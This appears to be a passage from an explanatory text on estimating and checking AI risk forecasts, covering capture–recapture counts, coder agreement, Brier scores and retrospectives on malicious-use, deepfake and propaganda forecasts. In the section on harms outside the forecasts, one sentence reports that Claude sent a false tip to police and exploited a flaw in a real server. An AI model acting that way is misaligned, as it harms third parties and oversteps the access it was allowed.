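where S is the number of different risks found, f is the number that only one team found, and k is the number of teams. If four teams find 50 risks and 20 of these appear on only one list, the estimate is 50 + 20 × 3/4 = 65. The formula still cannot account for a risk that no team was in a position to notice.

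Estimates can also be too high. A team of engineers and a team of parents may list few of the same risks because they know about different things. A list may also contain risks that could never happen. If six of team B's 24 risks are impossible and team A listed none of those six, removing them lowers the estimate from 60 to 30 × 18 / 12 = 45.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on a large computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared the results of a simple text search with a reliable record of which parts of the proof used which others. About 18% of the links the search found were false, which made the capture–recapture estimate 1.22 times the true number.

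NASA's documents also had a fixed set of defects, while an app can acquire new risks with every update. Once someone has checked the lists for duplicates and impossible risks, a high estimate is a good reason to hold another workshop. A low estimate does little to justify stopping, especially if the teams were alike.

Another approach from software testing is to plant known defects and count how many the testers find. A risk team could similarly give participants a description of a product as it was before a real incident, without mentioning the incident. If participants anticipate eight out of ten such incidents, the method looks promising. But Briand and colleagues cite a warning that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Incidents that made the news may also be easier to guess, and some participants will remember them.

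### Agreement between coders

All these estimates depend on someone deciding which risks are the same. To check those decisions, two people can sort the same risks separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that incident researchers use.

Suppose that two coders sort 50 risks of the chatbot. Each puts 15 under overreliance, 15 under manipulation and 20 under privacy. They agree on all 20 privacy risks but on only ten in each of the other categories, so they agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Coders who assigned categories at random at the same rates would agree 34% of the time (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²). Kappa is then

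(0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.70

If the researchers merge overreliance and manipulation into one category, the coders agree on everything and kappa rises to 1, but the coders are no better at distinguishing a user who relies too much on the app from one whom the app has manipulated. A high kappa may therefore mean only that the categories are broad.

Agreement between researchers also depends on how difficult the question is. When Barnett and colleagues selected papers for their review of scenario methods, two of them screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until they reached a kappa of 0.94, and one then screened the remaining 355 alone. That is a reasonable way to save work on a yes-or-no question, but researchers who have to choose among 50 kinds of impact would probably agree less.

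Merging and splitting risks also changes comparisons between groups. In their study of AI in the news, Kieslich and colleagues listed "hacking", which only technology developers raised, separately from "cybersecurity", which only news consumers raised. If they had merged the two, the list would have had 49 impacts instead of 50, and the number raised by only one group would have fallen from 20 to 18.

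The effect on capture–recapture is much larger. Here are the estimates for teams A and B if a strict, a moderate and a generous reader compare the same two lists:

| Reader | Risks judged to be shared | Different risks found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 46 | 90 | 44 |
| Moderate | 12 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Generous | 16 | 38 | 45 | 7 |

A strict reader might treat "users see less of their friends" and "users become isolated" as different risks, while a generous reader would treat them as one. Both choices are defensible, but the first suggests that most risks have yet to be found, and the second that few remain. Researchers should therefore publish the original entries as well as the merged list, and have at least two people match the entries independently.

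### A 2018 report on malicious use

A documented case shows that a risk is real, even if its frequency remains almost unknown. Agreement between coders does not show this, so it is useful to go back to old warnings and look for documented cases.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They considered AI technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, to enable new ones, and to make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

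Some of their examples came true at least in part. One was a highly realistic video of a state leader making inflammatory comments. In March 2022, a fake video of this kind showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, but it was less realistic than forecast. Stallard reports in *Democracy in the era of deepfakes* that it was crude and that the major platforms quickly removed it.

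Brundage and colleagues also expected attackers to impersonate people with synthetic speech. Criminals have since done this to steal money, and the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues collected include imitations of company executives.

Other forecasts are harder to score, even when they have a clear deadline. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months, but they point out that it can be difficult to tell whether an attack used AI, human labour or simple automation.

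A scenario's level of detail also affects how well it can be checked against later events. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb joins a ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister. This is so specific that it will almost certainly never happen as written. The broader heading, terrorists who misuse commercial AI systems, includes drones that deliver explosives, but Islamic State was already attacking with cheap hobby drones before 2018, so later drone attacks would not show much foresight. A fair score would have required deciding in advance how similar an event must be to count.

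### Deepfakes in the 2020 US election

Before working on the news scenarios with Kieslich, Diakopoulos wrote *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (2019) for Nieman Lab with the ethicist Deborah Johnson. The article describes seven ways to misuse deepfakes. They wanted the stories to be plausible, and asked readers what could make them less probable. *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes* (Diakopoulos and Johnson, 2019) developed the work for an academic audience.

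None of the seven scenarios is known to have happened in the 2020 campaign. Two of them could not have happened as written, because they had Donald Trump facing either Elizabeth Warren or Pete Buttigieg in the general election, and the Democrats nominated Joe Biden.

Events similar to two of the scenarios happened later. In one scenario, a rival leaks fake audio of Bernie Sanders insulting the people of Iowa. In October 2023, a fake clip of the British politician Keir Starmer swearing at staff circulated online. In the other scenario, a fake video of the Reverend Al Sharpton directs Black voters to the wrong polling places. The closest later case is probably a robocall in the 2024 US primaries that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. Common Dreams' *10 Actions Every Campaign Can Take to Make A Difference Against Deepfakes* mentions this robocall.

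The scenarios were therefore better at describing methods of deception than at predicting when or where people would use them. The consequences they describe are also hard to check. In the Warren scenario, a fake video produces record turnout among Trump's supporters. But The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* notes that it is difficult to quantify how much deepfakes affected the outcome of even the 2024 election.

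### The 2021 workshop on propaganda

In October 2021, 30 experts met for two days to discuss how language models could change influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to shape opinion. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) builds on that meeting and lists seven possible changes, including more propagandists, larger campaigns, personal persuasion by chatbots, and propaganda that is more convincing and harder to discover.

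They left open the question of when easy-to-use text generators would become public. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two months before they published. They also expected propaganda to become cheaper, which looks right judging by the trust-and-safety experts' example of a one-person campaign in ten languages. The election specialists among those experts, however, expected a smaller change in their own field.

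A report that counted a million AI-written posts would not show that propaganda had become more persuasive. Goldstein and colleagues warn that researchers often measure clicks and shares, which are poor evidence of influence. They cite a study of American Twitter users in 2017, which found that interacting with Russian propaganda accounts had no substantial effect on political attitudes.

The forecast about detection is even harder to check because a company's threat report can list only the operations that the company caught. If AI makes propaganda harder to detect, such reports might contain fewer cases as the problem grows. With a platform's permission, investigators could get better evidence by planting accounts that post AI-written text and measuring how many the platform's staff find.

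### Harms outside the forecasts

Sexual deepfakes are the most obvious gap. The Cairo Review notes that face-swapping is most common in intimate images made without consent, and Li and colleagues found many such incidents. None of Brundage and colleagues' scenarios involves such images. Diakopoulos and Johnson came closest with a scenario in which a foreign power sends voters fake sexual images of themselves, but its aim is to keep them from voting.

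Forecasters sometimes anticipated the damage but not the motive. Brundage and colleagues described attackers who flood information channels with noise, and Goldstein and colleagues worried about fake comments overwhelming public consultations. But magazines had to close their submission portals without any hostile campaign, because many people sent in poor AI-written stories.

The three forecasts also omit AI agents that do harm without a malicious user. In 2026, for example, Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and exploited a flaw in a real server. Brundage and colleagues had expected automated hacking, but they deliberately limited their report to people and organisations that use AI to undermine someone's security. Goldstein and colleagues limited theirs to text and influence operations. It would be unfair to call these omissions mistakes, but a government that had relied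 on all three forecasts would still have been unprepared for such agents. It is therefore important that someone checks for risks that none of the reports cover.

### When a warning prevents the harm

A harm may fail to appear because people acted on the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, held a series of meetings in 2019 to make it harder for digital forgeries to subvert the 2020 election. The absence of a major deepfake scandal in 2020 could mean that such efforts worked, that the danger was small, or that propagandists had simpler methods. Diakopoulos and Johnson had themselves noted that a video of Nancy Pelosi, altered with simple tools, readily found an audience.

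An election that passes without disruption is weak evidence about who was right about the risk of deepfakes. Suppose an expert gives a deepfake a 40% chance of disrupting the election without new safeguards and a 10% chance with them, while a sceptic puts it at 2% either way. Platforms then adopt the safeguards, and no deepfake disrupts the election. The expert had given this outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 98%, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. Without the safeguards, the same outcome would have favoured the sceptic by a factor of 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.63.

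Forecasters can also abuse this uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues described attacks that were likely "if adequate defenses are not developed". The condition is sensible, but unless someone defines "adequate" in advance, forecasters can claim to have been right whether or not attacks occur, by saying afterwards that the defences were inadequate or that they worked.

Failed attempts are more informative. The fake Zelensky video seems to have done little damage, but it showed that someone was willing to make one. Researchers can also compare places that adopted a safeguard with similar places that did not, although the places that adopted it may already have faced more danger.

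### Records that make a fair check possible

Most old warnings are hard to score because nobody wrote down what would count as the warning coming true. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at the Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank, asked people to rate hypothetical election risks by likelihood and impact. Dated ratings like these at least let others check later whether the risks rated most likely were the ones that occurred.

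A team could go further and give probabilities. For the companion chatbot, one entry might look like this:

- **Event:** At least 10% of 15-year-olds in the city's annual school survey say they would tell a companion app about a serious worry before telling any person.
- **Deadline:** The survey of June 2029.
- **Probability:** 30% if the apps stay as they are, and 15% if the largest ones introduce a daily time limit by the end of 2027.
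- **Judge:** A researcher at the school authority who did not help to write the warning.

The survey takes place whether or not newspapers are interested, so it avoids the reporting bias of incident databases. The two probabilities account for prevention, because the judge can use the one whose condition came true.

After several years, the team could calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the team gave three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happened, its score would be (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3, or about 0.05. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Three events are far too few to judge a method, so teams would have to pool their records.

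The team should also record the original wording of each risk, who took part, and any ideas the group rejected. If a rejected idea later comes true, the fault lies in how the group chose its risks. If a harm occurs that nobody mentioned, the team needs different participants or a different method. Someone therefore has to record harms that were on no list, because the Brier score covers only the events the team thought to predict.
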